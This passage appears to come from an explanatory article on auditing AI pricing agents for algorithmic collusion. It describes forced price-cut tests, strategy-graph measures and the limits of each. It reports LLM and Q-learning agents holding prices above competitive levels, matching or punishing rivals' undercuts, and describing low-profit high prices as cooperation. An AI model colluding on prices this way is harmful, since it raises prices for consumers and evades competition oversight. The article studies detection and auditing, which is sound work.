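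What models write is a poor guide to whether they punish. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated in the tests. Lee found a similar gap in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. Gemini and Claude agents often wrote about stability and cooperation. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, regardless of the market, above the monopoly price of 2.05. Once the market had settled, these agents cut their own prices after only about one in five new undercuts.

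In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, prices stayed at 3.00. Each agent earned less than half the Nash profit, but the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Prices in most markets with only GPT agents also drifted far above the monopoly level, where the sellers would have earned more by competing. Lee observed undercuts as they happened instead of forcing them, so the response rates are less reliable evidence about punishment than a comparison of two copies.

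### Mapping every response

A forced cut tests one situation at a time, but if a policy is simple enough, an auditor can ask what it would do in every situation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes doing this with policies that have stopped learning and always respond the same way to the same situation.

Their smallest example has two sellers and three prices: low (the Nash price), medium and high (the monopoly price). Each agent looks only at the previous round's prices, so there are nine possible states. The auditor asks both agents what they would charge after each state and draws an arrow to the state that results. The arrows eventually lead to an *attractor*, a state or cycle of states where the market remains. The table shows one competitive pair of policies and one collusive pair.

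| Prices in the last round | Next prices, competitive pair | Next prices, collusive pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | Both low | Both high |
| Both low | Both low | Both high |
| Any of the other seven states | Both low | Both low |

The attractor is "both low" for the competitive pair and "both high" for the collusive pair. If one collusive seller undercuts, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price. This punishment changes the shape of the map, and two measures detect the change.

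*Attractor in-degree* is the number of states that lead directly to the attractor, including the attractor itself. It is 9 for the competitive pair, because every state leads directly to low prices. It is 2 for the collusive pair, because only "both high" and "both low" lead directly to high prices.

*Maximum betweenness* measures bottlenecks. For each state outside the attractor, the auditor counts how many states pass through it on their way to the attractor, including the state itself, and takes the largest count. This is 1 for the competitive pair and 8 for the collusive pair, where the other seven states must all pass through "both low".

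Neither measure requires the auditor to know costs, demand or even which state has which price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculated them for all 101 Nash equilibria that arise in this small game at different levels of patience. Average betweenness was 1.0 in equilibria they classed as competitive, 5.3 in partly collusive ones and 7.5 in fully collusive ones. Average in-degree fell across the same three groups, from 6.8 to 4.3 to 2.5.

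They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices, which gives 225 states. The profit index correlated with betweenness (0.67), in-degree (−0.67) and the average number of steps to the attractor (0.57). These correlations are fairly strong, but even one of 0.67 leaves more than half the variation in profits unexplained. Part of the correlation with betweenness also comes from combining patient and impatient agents. It was 0.27 among agents with a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.73 among those with a discount factor of 0.95. Auditors have no general threshold for calling a map collusive, and a bottleneck can have an innocent cause, such as an operational constraint.

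The measures also miss sellers that would punish a cut forever. Suppose "both high" leads to itself, and the other eight states, including "both low", all lead to "both low". The map then has two separate parts. Sellers that start at the high price will stay there, because undercutting would end the high price permanently. But the measures cover only the larger part of the map, which looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classed as competitive, 27 contained an unused collusive strategy of this kind. An auditor who also knew the current prices could see which part of the map the market was in. The problem may be less common in practice, since the trained agents rarely learned such strategies.

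### What can go wrong in a test?

The most obvious obstacle is access, because both methods need the agents or at least a way to query them, although neither needs their source code or training data. A real market is also harder to copy than a simulated one, because an auditor can copy an agent but not its customers. The auditor would have to simulate how many units each seller sells after the forced cut, to give the agents realistic information and to work out whether the cut was profitable. Testing therefore requires some of the demand modelling that a seller's own records had made unnecessary. Tran and Yu suggest that auditors who can't copy a market could compare forced cuts across similar markets instead, but the results would be less precise.

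Mapping every response also quickly becomes impractical. If two agents with 15 prices remember two rounds instead of one, the number of states rises from 225 to 50,625. Fish and colleagues' agents saw up to 100 rounds. With 15 prices, the number of states would then have 236 digits, even before counting the agents' notes. An auditor could sample some states, but might miss those that contain the punishment.

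Random outputs make forced cuts harder to interpret. In tests where nobody cut a price, two copies of a market with models on Tran and Yu's own computers gave the same answer in 94–98% of cases. For models reached through OpenAI's service, the figure was 23–45%, because the service does not reliably reuse the same random numbers. This noise doesn't favour either conclusion, but the auditor needs more tests to reach one. Random choices also turn each arrow on Eschenbaum and Meylahn's map into a set of probabilities, which their measures do not cover.

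An agent that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in the test. Tran and Yu took an agent that enforced a high price and trained it for another 50 steps against copies of itself. The copies still charged 2.00 and still matched a price cut at first, but the effect faded sooner, and a 10% cut was now profitable. An auditor testing the agent before and after this training would have reached opposite conclusions, even though the price had not changed.

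Behaviour can also depend on details that the test gets slightly wrong. Tran and Yu trained some agents by occasionally forcing them to respond to cheating with a price war. One of these agents later started a price war after a 20% cut from the monopoly price, but only matched a 20% cut from 2.00. Another started one in the third round but not in the fifty-first, so a test in a single situation could have missed either agent's price war.

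Test results also depend on the choice of rival. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired Q-learning agents that had trained separately, the average profit index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Collusion between two agents therefore doesn't show that either would collude with a different rival. An auditor also has to verify that the seller really uses the tested agent, especially if the seller knows what the test looks for.

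### From responses back to objectives

Even a perfectly measured response may not reveal an agent's objective. The agent trained against tit-for-tat and the agent trained against the cheating rival were both rewarded for their own long-run profit, yet one ignored price cuts and the other matched them. They responded differently because they had faced different rivals in training.

An auditor could easily misread a response of zero, because agents with different objectives can respond in nearly the same way. If an agent in this market maximised the two sellers' joint profit, a cut in its rival's price from 2.00 to 1.80 would lower the agent's own best price only from 1.92 to 1.91. Tran and Yu's deterred agents also kept their prices high and barely responded, but they were pursuing only their own profit.

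Matching a price cut is ambiguous as well. The agents that faced the cheating rival learned to match its cuts because doing so won them extra customers immediately. The cheater usually went back to the monopoly price in the next round whatever they did. Matching helped to keep prices high only when two such agents met. The auditor could correctly say that they enforced the price, but not that they had learned to match for that purpose.

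The agents also did not maximise their reward very well. Against the cheating rival, they would have earned about 5% more by answering each cheat with a costly price war, which would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers and never learned to do it. An auditor who assumed perfect maximisation might conclude that the agent cared little about future profit. But when Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training, the agent learned to use price wars in all four runs, even though its reward function was unchanged.

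Tests can reveal more about an objective when the auditor can change it. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of GPT-5.2's cartel-like sessions with the same prices, history and notes, but replaced the instruction to maximise long-run profit with one to maximise profit in the current round. The average response to a forced cut fell from 0.99 to 0.40, close to the 0.43 expected of an agent that maximises only current profit. The notes still included a rule to match cuts, so that rule alone does not explain GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour. This is unusually direct evidence that it had been matching cuts for the sake of future profit, though it comes from only four forced cuts in one session.

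An auditor who can't rewrite the instructions could change costs, demand or the importance of future rounds and see how the agents respond. As with a single agent observed in several environments, this could rule out some objectives, but only if the auditor knows how the agent turns an objective into behaviour. Reading the instructions is not a reliable substitute, because Fish and colleagues' two groups of GPT-4 agents had the same written top priority but settled on very different prices.
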